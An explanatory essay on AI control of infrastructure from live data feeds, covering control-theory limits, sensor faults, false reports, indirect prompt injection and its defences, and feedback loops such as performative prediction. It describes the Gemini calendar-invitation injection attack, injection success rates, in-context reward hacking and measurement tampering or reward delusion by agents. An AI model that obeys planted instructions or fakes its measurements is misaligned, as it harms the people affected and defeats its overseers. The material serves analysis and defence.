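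A valve that is equally likely to be open or closed has an entropy of one bit. A valve that is certainly closed has none. Control usually means moving a system from many possible states into a few desired ones, which lowers its entropy. Touchette and Lloyd compared a controller that acts without looking (open-loop control) with one that looks first (closed-loop control), and proved that:

$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X;C)$

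The entropy that a closed-loop controller can remove is at most the maximum it could remove blind, plus the information I that the controller C has gained about the system's state X. With one bit of sensing, the controller can therefore remove at most one bit of entropy beyond that blind maximum.

How much a data feed can improve a decision depends on the available actions. In the simplest example, a controller has a button that switches a valve between open and closed. If the controller doesn't know the valve's position, pressing the button leaves the position just as uncertain as before. If it checks first, which provides one bit of information, it can press the button only when the valve is open, so the valve always ends up closed. A different button that always closes the valve would require no information, because pressing it removes the uncertainty by itself.

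*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* compares a controller that uses sensor data to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that cools a gas by sorting its molecules. The demon has to know how fast each molecule is moving, so the accuracy of its measurements limits how well it can sort them.

The limit does not measure how useful a bit is. The burst sensor provides only about 0.07 bits a night, because bursts are so rare that there is little uncertainty to remove, yet it saves 8.32 of a possible 9.80. A sensor that detects whether the pump house lights are on could provide a full bit and save nothing. Touchette and Lloyd call limiting entropy a prerequisite for control, but say that control requires more.

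*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) states the limit for a single action. Some systems keep producing new disorder, so a controller needs new information at every step. Touchette and Lloyd use the logistic map, a short formula that produces chaos:

$x_{n+1} = r\,x_n(1 - x_n)$

At r = 4, a small error in x roughly doubles with each step, so the controller has to gain at least one bit per step to stop the uncertainty from growing. If the error grows by a factor of $2^{\lambda}$ per step, the controller needs at least λ bits per step.

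The purely physical version of the limit is too loose to matter to a utility. For an engine that turns measurements into usable energy, *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (2026) derives a ceiling on the heat it can draw, set by the rate at which it gains information for control. At room temperature, the ceiling is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Slow networks, poor sensors and sticking valves would limit the utility long before this ceiling did.

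### Google's cooling controller

Google's data centres are probably the best-known case of AI using a live feed to control industrial equipment. From 2016, a system recommended settings for fans, ventilation and other cooling equipment, and staff decided whether to apply them. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), this cut those cooling systems' energy use by around 40%. Staff found that applying the recommendations took too much effort and asked whether the system could do it itself.

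*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes Google's system for controlling data centre cooling. Every five minutes, software in the cloud takes a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use, and the system picks the one predicted to use the least energy while meeting its safety constraints. It sends those actions to the data centre, where a local control system checks them against separate constraints before applying them.

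Google lists eight safety mechanisms. The system estimates its confidence in each of billions of possible actions and discards those with low confidence. Two layers of software verify each instruction. The cloud system and the physical equipment stay in constant communication, and continuous monitoring checks for breaches of the constraints. After a breach, the controls switch automatically to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to avoid sudden changes. Conventional rules can take over as a backup, and operators can override the AI at any time. The confidence estimates and constant communication seem especially relevant to the silent-sensor problem, since both could stop the system from acting with high confidence on readings it no longer has.

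The controller improved energy efficiency by 12% at launch and by about 30% nine months later, compared with performance before AI control. Google gave up some savings for safety by limiting the controller to a narrower operating range than it could have used. That may be why it saved less than the earlier recommendation system, although the two figures may have different baselines.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of live data on the savings. The conventional controls that the AI replaced must also have responded to current temperatures, so the 30% is the gain from using those readings better. The savings improved over nine months as the number of recorded training examples grew from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million, not because the readings became fresher. An operator described the system learning to use winter weather to make colder water, which requires both a current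 temperature and a record of what worked before. Gamble and Gao worked on the project they were reporting on.

Later results were smaller. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz, 2022) reports live experiments with the building-systems company Trane at two facilities, with energy savings of about 9% and 13%. The paper lists evaluation among the main difficulties. The same week can't be rerun in the same building to compare control methods. All of these systems were specialised models trained for cooling. They show that a learned model with frequent readings can control equipment well enough to save energy, but a general model would have to be tested separately.

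### How close live data could come to complete foresight

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a machine with far more data than the thousands of sensors that can save a data centre 30%. It reads all 150 million books ever written in a few hours, sees through satellites, robots and hundreds of millions of surveillance cameras, watches every television broadcast, and listens to every radio station and phone call. He thinks it would quickly understand the world in far more detail than any person could, but he doesn't go as far as saying it could foresee nearly everything.

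An AI system could plausibly read all 150 million books. If a book takes 100,000 tokens, they come to 15 trillion tokens, which would cost just under $40 million at GPT-5.4's June 2026 price of $2.50 per million. Watching 300 million cameras would cost far more, about $16 billion a day at the same price, if each sent one picture a second and each picture took 250 tokens. Cheaper models and ordinary filtering software could greatly reduce this cost, though a filter may discard a picture that matters.

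*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) makes the more modest forecast that computers will see every object of 50 centimetres or more on Earth every day, weather permitting. Such a feed would still miss objects that are smaller, indoors or under cloud. Even if each daily picture arrived instantly, the latest one would be half a day old on average when used.

Russell calls it a common mistake to attribute omniscience to superintelligent machines. Knowing the future completely would require knowing the exact present state of the world, which no physical process can determine. It would also require simulating the world, including the machine running the simulation, faster than events happen. He thinks many useful things are still predictable at the right level of description. For example, he could say almost a year ahead which room he would teach in, but not to the millimetre where he would stand.

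The town's water use works the same way. Suppose 8,000 households each use 150 litres a day on average, with a standard deviation of 75. A forecast for one household is typically off by half the average. If households vary independently, most of the differences cancel out, and the standard deviation for the whole town is 0.6% of the total. Households would not vary independently in a heatwave, when many water their gardens at once, but a weather forecast could help predict the increase.

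Some variables have no sensor. The utility can measure pressure everywhere and still not know how thin a buried pipe has become, or that a builder plans to dig through it tomorrow. People are especially hard to predict from the outside. Russell points out that humans can simulate other people's minds with their own, whereas machines have to work from behaviour and scientific literature. He expects machines to learn to predict people eventually, but later than they gain most other abilities.

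Chaos limits prediction even when sensors cover everything. With the logistic map at r = 4, an initial error of one part in a million grows to fill the whole range after about 20 steps. Each thousandfold improvement in sensor precision extends the forecast by only ten steps, so better sensors soon stop helping much. Fresh readings can still correct the forecast as the process unfolds, so a controller may be able to hold a chaotic system steady even if it can't predict where the system would have gone otherwise.

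Knowledge can also be slow to obtain because the events that would produce it have not happened yet. Russell notes that any scientist, human or machine, who wants to find out whether a drug cures a cancer in an animal must either wait several weeks for an experiment or run an accurate simulation, and some of the biology needed for the simulation is still unknown. A machine could speed up science considerably by running many experiments in parallel, but the animals would still take just as long to respond.

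Finally, foresight is worth little if the system can do little with it. Suppose the east-side valve is so worn that closing it prevents only 5% of the loss from a burst. Without a sensor, the best choice is now to leave the valve open, at an expected cost of 20 a night. The burst sensor lowers this cost to 19.73, so the sensor's value falls from 8.32 to 0.27. Even a perfect sensor would be worth only 0.80.

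This is also the easiest limit to remove. Russell expects machines to control thousands or millions of robots, and he says software already affects people through billions of phone and computer screens. If the utility replaces the worn valve, the sensor is worth 8.32 again without any extra readings.

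## False readings and hidden instructions in the feed

A feed into a general model can go wrong in three ways. A pressure gauge can break and give a false reading for the main. Someone can submit a false report, such as a fake call about a burst main. And someone can hide an instruction in the data, such as a line in the repair log saying to close valve 14, which the model then follows as if the engineer had typed it. Engineers have dealt with faults and false reports for as long as they have built automatic controls. Hidden instructions became a problem with language models, and the older defences do little against them.

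### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX, had an automatic system called MCAS that pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, appeared too high. Albright (2019), a pilot, explains that Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines would have made it unstable in some rare conditions. MCAS was ordinary control software with no AI, and it took the angle from a single sensor.

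That sensor was misaligned and reported too high an angle. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed nine contributing factors in its final report, including the reliance on one sensor. Bellamy (2019) summarises the committee's 89 findings as a combination of the sensor, design flaws in MCAS, poor oversight of certification, and gaps in pilot reporting and training. Associated Press' *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019) reports that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly when MCAS malfunctioned. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed with 157 people on board, again after MCAS acted on a faulty angle reading.

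A closed loop can make up for a wrong forecast, but it can't make up for a wrong reading. With a correct gauge, the town's storage tank settled 20 cubic metres short. Now suppose the level gauge reads 30 too high. The controller still settles when the gauge shows a shortfall of 20, but the tank is really 50 short. If d is the unexpected demand, g the strength of the correction and b the gauge's error, the true shortfall is:

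$s = \frac{d}{g} + b$

A stronger correction shrinks the first term but doesn't change the second, because the loop adjusts the water to bring the sensor's reading to the target, even if that reading is wrong. On the Lion Air flight, each time MCAS pushed the nose down, the misaligned sensor still showed too high an angle, so MCAS pushed again.

A general model might handle a false angle-of-attack reading better than MCAS did, because it could compare the reading with the airspeed, the altitude and what the crew were saying, but only if its developers supplied those data. The 737 MAX had a second angle-of-attack sensor, but MCAS did not use it.

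### A false report from a genuine account

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, the Associated Press's Twitter account falsely reported two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. Hackers had taken over the account after phishing attempts on the agency's corporate network, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). The Dow Jones index fell about 1%, from 14,697 to 14,554, and quickly recovered. KQED (2013) cites a Reuters estimate that the drop wiped $136.5 billion off the S&P 500. The price of oil and the yield on US government bonds also dipped (Associated Press, 2013). The agency published its correction five minutes after the tweet.

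It is unclear how much of the selling after the false AP tweet came from trading programs that read the news automatically rather than from people. The tweet would have passed any check that software could easily make, because it came from the right account, in the usual form, on a subject the agency covers. ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013) reports that Twitter suspended the account after 15 minutes and about 4,000 retweets. The retweets added no evidence, because they all repeated one message, but a model that counted how many pages carried the claim would have rated it more likely as it spread.

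Sensor spoofing does the same to a physical feed by sending false signals to a sensor or its data channel. For example, someone could open a tap on the short pipe leading to the east-side gauge, and the gauge would correctly report low pressure at that spot while the rest of the main was fine. Spoofing differs from a fault mainly in its timing. If the gauge fails at random on one night in 100 and a main bursts on one night in 50, the two coincide on one night in 5,000, but an attacker can choose to spoof the gauge on a night when a main bursts.

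Checking a second source can expose a false report, and the wait often does little harm. In the previous section's burst sensor example, 28% of alarms are real, each hour of delay in a real burst costs 100, and closing the valve at every alarm costs 10 per alarm. If the utility instead waits five minutes for a crew who can tell for certain whether the main has burst, and closes the valve only for real bursts, the average cost falls to about 5.1 per alarm. Waiting stays cheaper up to about 15 minutes. Waiting was riskier for traders in 2013, because if the news had been true, those who sold first would have lost the least.

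### Instructions hidden in data

A thermostat compares a temperature reading with a setting. A false reading can make it heat an empty house but can't make it unlock the front door, because its program uses the reading only to control the heating. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the text of a web page as one sequence of tokens, and processes them all with the same weights. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give some parts more authority than others, but the model learns this only as a tendency, which unusual wording can override.

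Older software had a similar problem. If a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, the visitor can write text that runs as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. Nobody has found an equally reliable way to separate instructions from other text inside a language model, which is useful because it interprets whatever it reads.

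Attackers can hide instructions in a feed, which researchers call indirect prompt injection. A feed is vulnerable if strangers can add text to it. A gauge that can send only a number between 0 and 10 cannot carry an instruction, but a repair log, a resident's email or a device name can. The phone readings that Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4 could too, because they included the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks, and anyone can choose the name of their own network.

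Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, used calendar invitations to operate devices in a home through Google's Gemini assistants. They put instructions in the event titles and sent the invitations to their own accounts. When the user asked about upcoming events, the titles entered Gemini's context, and later in the conversation Gemini opened the windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights without being asked. The attacker needed no special equipment, but did need the victim's email address and a way to get the invitation onto the victim's calendar, which is easiest if the victim accepts invitations from everyone or already knows the attacker.

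Gemini's design already included a barrier against this. Separate agents handled the calendar, the email and the home devices, each with a private context, and only a central model could call them. But the central model had to read the calendar agent's output, including the event titles, to answer the user, so the planted text reached the one component that could call the home agent.

The researchers rated the risk of each of the paper's 14 scenarios with a method adapted from a car-industry security standard. The impact score is the worst of four scores, for money, daily life, safety and privacy. The likelihood score is the average of six scores, each from 0 to 3, for factors such as the equipment and expertise an attacker needs. The home attacks average 2.5 for likelihood, and 2.4 or higher counts as very likely.

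| Scenarios | Risk without defences | Estimated risk with defences |
|---|---|---|
| Opening windows, streaming video of the user, stealing emails, a self-spreading worm | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Switching on the boiler, switching lights, locating the user, abusive messages | High | Low |
| Spam, deleting events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
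| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

Ten of the 14 scenarios (71%) rate high or above, slightly less than the 73% that Nassi and colleagues state. They did not run all 14 themselves. They took the disinformation attack from another researcher's work and described the worm as something an attacker could build.

The right-hand column is their judgment, because they did not attack a defended system. They assumed that, against a full set of defences, an attacker would need months of preparation, AI expertise, a cluster of processors and inside knowledge of the safeguards. On those assumptions the likelihood score falls to 1.17, just below the 1.2 at which "unlikely" becomes "moderately likely". Raising any of the six scores by one point would return the window attack to high risk.

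Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. By the time they published, Google had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers that look for injected instructions. Google thanked the researchers but called their techniques theoretical, although they had sent it videos of the attacks working. Google validated the fixes through internal testing.

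### How often attacks on 2026 models succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 prompt injection attempts on 13 models from late 2025. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the model took a specified harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply. Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents that used tools, including home automation, and in 2.5% of attempts on coding agents.

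In one scenario, a planted message led an assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user would then have missed the email, as a utility would miss a warning from a silenced sensor.

Competitors could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. An attacker who can adapt over several turns might succeed more often.

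Gray Swan has since built test sets from attacks that worked, and developers have run newer models on them. Anthropic reported results for a set from early 2026. According to TechFeed, that set has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and control of a computer screen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for a set of 1,810 attacks covering the same kinds of work. The table shows the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

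| Model | Anthropic's results | OpenAI's results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 8.5% |

Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% are not directly comparable, because GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on OpenAI's set than on Anthropic's. Each company was also reporting on its own product. Google published no injection rate for its Gemini 3 models, according to a mid-2026 VentureBeat comparison. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, so Google's models seem to have improved.

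Attack success rates differ widely between scenarios, which the averages don't show. Single attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20% of the time. If attempts were independent, the second figure would be 38%, so every attempt must fail in some scenarios while attempts succeed easily in others. Anthropic also let an automated attacker make 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where Opus 5 operated a computer. Without extra safeguards, 0.54% of attempts succeeded when the model reasoned before acting. All of these successes were in one scenario, where the rate was therefore about 7.5%.

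The rates also depend on who is attacking. GPT-Red, an automated attacker built by OpenAI, succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. OpenAI has since trained models against GPT-Red. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks typed into the chat and 3.77% of indirect ones hidden in other content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The model was about 75 times as likely to fail on indirect attacks. Astra reduced the indirect rate to 0.21%, but its 8.5% failure rate on Gray Swan's attacks shows that other attackers can still succeed.

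Models seem to resist some types of attack much better than others. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models by planting text in documents they used to write compliance paperwork. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 10.7% of cases on average, but in no more than 5% for four types of attack, including attempts to override its instructions or extract data. If falsification was the only other type, and all five count equally, falsification attacks succeeded about 45% of the time. The much older GPT-4o failed every falsification trial. A model that has learned to ignore planted commands may still treat a planted lie about a product as ordinary data.

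### Redundant sensors and shared causes

Suppose each of three pressure gauges gives a wrong reading on 1% of nights, and software goes with the majority. If the gauges fail independently, the majority is wrong on about one night in 3,400. If a fraction β of the faults has a cause that affects all three gauges at once, and p is the chance that any one gauge is wrong, the majority is wrong with a probability of about:

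$P \approx \beta p + 3\big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$

With β at only 10%, this rises to one night in 800. More gauges would shrink the second term but not the first, which alone is one night in 1,000. A hard frost, a shared power supply or a technician who miscalibrated every gauge could make the gauges go wrong together. One attacker with network access could do the same, in which case β is close to 1 and the extra gauges add almost no protection.

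When two sensors disagree, a system can't tell from their readings alone which one is wrong. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors and stays off when they disagree, which works because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. A system that can't safely switch off needs a third reading to help identify the faulty one.

Comparing different quantities often helps more than buying more gauges of the same type. If meters show 50 cubic metres flowing into a tank and 60 flowing out, the volume in the tank must fall by 10. If the level gauge shows no change, something is wrong, and an attacker trying to hide this would have to fake all three readings consistently.

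Redundancy is a weak defence against hidden instructions. Three copies of one model that read the same repair log would probably all follow the same planted instruction. Models from different companies share weaknesses too. The 44 attacks in Gray Swan's set that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. One attack template, with minimal changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

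### What a signature proves

A gauge can use a secret key to attach a digital signature to each reading. The receiving software can then confirm which device sent the reading and that nobody altered it on the way. This stops an attacker on the network from inventing readings. If the gauge also signs the time, the software can reject an old reading that an attacker has recorded and sent again.

Signatures would not have prevented any of the three cases above. The Lion Air sensor would have signed the wrong angle. The hackers controlled the Associated Press account, so a signature issued through it would have been valid. The calendar invitations did come from the people who appeared to have sent them. A signature shows who sent a message, so it protects against false content only if the sender is honest and correct. It also makes the sender easier to hold responsible, and it lets software treat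 a message from the utility's own crew differently from one from a stranger.

### Separating data from instructions

Developers can train models to ignore commands in data, and the falling rates suggest this works up to a point. They can also label the data, as Microsoft does with spotlighting, a technique that sets untrusted text apart, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Both approaches still depend on the model to treat data differently from commands. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

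A separate program can inspect the data before the model acts on them. Anthropic calls its versions probes. In coding tests on Opus 5 with reasoning, they reduced the share of attack attempts that succeeded from 0.56% to 0.18%. They made no measurable difference in the computer-use tests without reasoning. For browsing, Anthropic combines probes on incoming data with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. Attackers made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, and none succeeded against Opus 5 with these safeguards, compared with 3.7% of attempts without them.

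Zero successes in 1,290 attempts is a strong result, but it does not show that the true rate is zero. If the attempts were independent, the rate could still be as high as about 0.23% at the 95% confidence level. Attempts within a scenario are probably not independent, however, and with no successes in 129 scenarios, up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable.

A stricter approach takes the decision away from the model. In information-flow control, software labels each piece of data by its source, and the label carries over to anything derived from it. The software then refuses certain actions if untrusted data could have influenced them. Microsoft built one such system, FIDES. Nassi and colleagues recommend a similar rule that an assistant that has just read outside data must get the user's confirmation before starting another agent.

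Such a rule doesn't depend on how cleverly an attacker words the text, but it also blocks useful requests. For example, a resident's call about low pressure is untrusted data, but the utility wants its model to act on it. As a compromise, a model without tools can read the call and fill in a form with a street, a time and one of five types of complaint. The model that controls the valves receives only the form. Because the form accepts only listed values, it can't pass on an instruction, but it would still accept a false complaint about a real street.

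### Asking a person first

Asking users to confirm an action works best when the action is obviously out of place. Someone who has just asked about Tuesday's meetings will probably notice a question about opening the bedroom window. The harmful actions in Gray Swan's scenarios were harder to spot because they were always related to the task. If an assistant is sorting emails and asks to mark one as read, the user has little reason to be suspicious. The history of tool calls might reveal the attack, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people to check effectively.

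What triggers the question also matters. OpenAI gives its agents a policy on when they must stop and ask the user. In tests with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, the policy reduced the share of tasks in which GPT-5.6 Sol did something unintended from 18.8% to 8.0%. For Astra, which made far fewer mistakes without the policy, the share fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. These tests mostly measured carelessness, though. A planted instruction that takes over a model could also make it skip the question, so for serious actions it is safer to have separate software require an answer.

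The person then has to understand the situation and have time to respond. Boeing followed official guidance that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. Investigators found that the crew did not understand the malfunction or know how to resolve it, and that repeated MCAS activations were part of the reason Boeing's assumptions about their response were wrong.

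An engineer approving valve changes has more time but may pay less attention. If the model sends 40 approval requests a day and an attacker plants one a month, the engineer sees about 1,200 genuine requests for each false one and will soon approve them by habit. The utility could require approval only for changes that are hard to reverse, and show where each request came from. An engineer might approve "Close valve 14?" without thinking, but would be much more likely to notice a problem if the request included "Source: a note from an unknown sender."

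## When a system's actions change what its sensors report

A feed can mislead a system without any fault or attacker, because the system's own actions affect the readings it gets next. An action can change the world, so that the sensors correctly report a situation the system helped to create. An action can instead change only the readings, which is a separate problem that needs a different remedy.

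### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Suppose a traffic service forecasts how full a bridge will be tomorrow, as a percentage of its capacity. Drivers read the forecast, and the busier it says the bridge will be, the more of them take another route. If they expected an empty bridge, they would fill it. Each point in the forecast keeps b points of traffic away:

$\text{outcome} = 100 - b \times \text{forecast}$

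The service uses each day's outcome as the next day's forecast.

| Day | Forecast when b = 0.5 | Forecast when b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 75 | 40 |
| 3 | 62.5 | 52 |
| 4 | 68.8 | 37.6 |
| 5 | 65.6 | 54.9 |
| 10 | 66.7 | 22.0 |

With b at 0.5, the forecast settles at 66.7 and is then correct every day. With b at 1.2, the swings grow until, after about two weeks, the bridge is empty one day and full the next, even though the traffic counters work perfectly throughout.

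Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. Besides traffic, they mention crime forecasts that change where police go and share price forecasts that move prices. They describe retraining on the latest data as:

$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$

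Here θ stands for the model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results when people act on that model's predictions, and ℓ is the prediction error. Each new model is the best one for the data the previous model led to. A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model, as it does at 66.7.

A stable forecast also exists when b is 1.2. It is about 45.5, and it would be exactly right if the service ever published it. Retraining moves away from it, because each day's error is 1.2 times the previous day's, in the opposite direction. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model:

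$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$

The sensitivity ε is how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The error function has minimum curvature γ, and β limits how fast its slope can change. For squared error on the bridge, γ and β are equal, so the condition becomes b < 1. If ε reaches the limit, retraining can fail to converge.

The tank controller in earlier sections became unstable for a similar reason, but the engineer chose how strongly it reacted. Here b depends on the drivers, and Perdomo and colleagues assume that the forecaster generally doesn't know how people will respond.

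The service can still steady its forecast by reacting less to the latest outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a synthesis of this research, describes a form of retraining that adds a penalty to slow changes and prevent large jumps. If the bridge service moves its forecast only halfway towards each new outcome, it goes from 50 to 45 to 45.5 and stays there, even with b at 1.2. Forecasting the average of all past outcomes also works, giving 50, 40, 46, 45.6 and 45.5. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for any method that updates as data arrive and whose average error ends up no worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

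A forecast based on a long average would take weeks to reflect a lane that closed overnight. Averaging also can't help if no stable forecast exists. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome jumps from one extreme to the other at a threshold. If every driver stays away when the forecast is 50 or more and everyone comes when it is lower, retraining makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 100 forever, and no published number can be right.

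### Stable forecasts with bad results

Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that charges high interest to applicants with a high predicted risk of default, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose 4% of a group would default at the normal interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the actual default rate. The bank first predicts 4%, then 6%, then 7%, and eventually settles at 8%. The prediction is then exactly right, so the bank sees no sign of a problem in its records, even though the higher interest causes half of the defaults.

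A stable model isn't necessarily accurate either. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that search for a stable model converge on the one with the highest possible error, measured on the data each model produces. This happens when the sensitivity is between half the convergence limit and the limit itself. Perdomo and colleagues show that, under some further conditions, the stable model is close to the most accurate one if people respond only weakly, so the worst cases need fairly strong feedback.

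Training a model to minimise the error it will have after people respond can produce a more troubling result. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, but the same numbers could describe a video service. Suppose a group of viewers chooses thrillers 70% of the time when the service forecasts 50%, and every ten points added to the forecast raises that share by two points. A forecast of 75% is stable, because 75% of choices are then thrillers. But a forecast of 83% has a lower average squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188), although only 77% of choices turn out to be thrillers. The exaggerated forecast makes the viewers' choices more uniform and therefore easier to predict. Ordinary retraining would not find this forecast, because it treats the data as given, but a system that optimised its long-run accuracy could.

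### Feedback without retraining

A general model can be part of such a loop while its weights stay fixed, because software adds the results of the model's earlier actions to its context. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), Pan, Jones and colleagues describe an agent that posts on Twitter to increase engagement. It reads its earlier posts and makes the next ones more controversial, which increases both engagement and toxicity.

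Reward hacking means scoring well on a stated measure in a way that defeats its purpose. Pan and colleagues found that it can develop in context when a model keeps refining one output, such as a post, or when it changes its overall approach to a task. They warned that tests on fixed datasets miss both, because the model's outputs never come back to it as input. This limitation comes from the test, so it applies to newer models as well as the older ones they studied.

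The bridge forecast went wrong by overshooting, but the Twitter agent moves steadily towards what its instructions reward, so making it react more slowly would not fix it. Nor would better data, since the engagement figures are already accurate. The utility could face a similar problem if its model were set to minimise pumping costs and kept lowering the pressure each night because that was cheaper. To avoid this, the utility would have to include the pressure in people's homes in the model's target.

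### Programs that react to one another

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply within minutes and then rebounded, in an event known as the flash crash. Staff of the two US market regulators published their findings that September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. They concluded that it was triggered by a trader trying to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the trader could have sold them as a block or managed the sale personally, but used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

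High volume usually means that many people are willing to buy, so the rule looks sensible. But the program's own sales affected the volume. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought its contracts and then began reselling them to one another. The regulators called this a "hot-potato" effect, in a passage quoted by Mother Jones (2010). The reselling counted as volume, so the rule called for faster selling even though few new buyers had arrived.

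As a simplified example, suppose each contract the program sells adds five contracts to the next minute's volume. The program sells 9% of that volume, so each contract it sells leads it to sell 0.45 more in the next minute, and its selling rate levels off about 80% above what it would have been without the feedback. If each sale added more than about 11 contracts, the selling would keep accelerating. The actual number of contracts each sale added changed from minute to minute.

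Other programs carried the fall into the stock market. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the futures fell about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m., and that a fund tracking the index also fell 3% because traders who profit from price gaps between markets bought the cheap futures and sold shares. SEC and CFTC (2010) report that the S&P 500 was down 4.35% on the day at 2:40 and 8.58% a few minutes later. In their preliminary account, the rebound began when an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading.

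*The Flash Crash*, a study based on detailed trading records, cites a survey in which over 80% of US retail advisers named "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" as the main cause of that day's volatility. But the study found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and had traded in the same way on the three previous days. This is consistent with the regulators' account. A strategy that had been harmless all week became part of a damaging loop when a very large seller tied its pace to the trading volume that the strategy produced. Testing either program alone would probably not have revealed this. A price limit in the selling program might have broken the loop, because the price, unlike the volume, showed that buyers were scarce.

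### Changing the reading instead of the world

In all these cases the data were true. The bridge was empty, and the contracts did change hands. In measurement tampering, by contrast, a system makes the measurements look good without bringing about what they are meant to measure.

Suppose the town's tank is low, and the utility scores its model on how close the gauge reading is to the target level. The model can run the pumps, which uses electricity, or change the gauge's calibration. Both produce the same reading and therefore the same score, so a system that also tries to save electricity will do better by recalibrating. Moving halfway each day, which steadied the bridge forecast, would only make the gauge's error grow more gradually.

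A system can change the data it receives without touching a sensor. If a utility scores a model on how few residents complain about low pressure, the model could reduce complaints by reopening a valve or by making the complaints line harder to reach.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), examined what ideal agents would do if they could control their own inputs. They imagined a delusion box, which sits between the agent and the world and runs any program the agent chooses:

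$o_t = d(a_t, o^e_t)$

The world produces the reading $o^e_t$, the box applies the agent's program $d$ to it, and the agent receives the result, $o_t$. The agent chooses the program as part of its action $a_t$. At first the box passes every reading through unchanged. Ring and Orseau considered four kinds of agent, each with a different goal.

A reinforcement-learning agent tries to maximise a reward that arrives with its readings, so it sets the box to report the maximum reward at every step. It does so, at the latest, once its estimate of the probability that the box exists exceeds:

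$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}$

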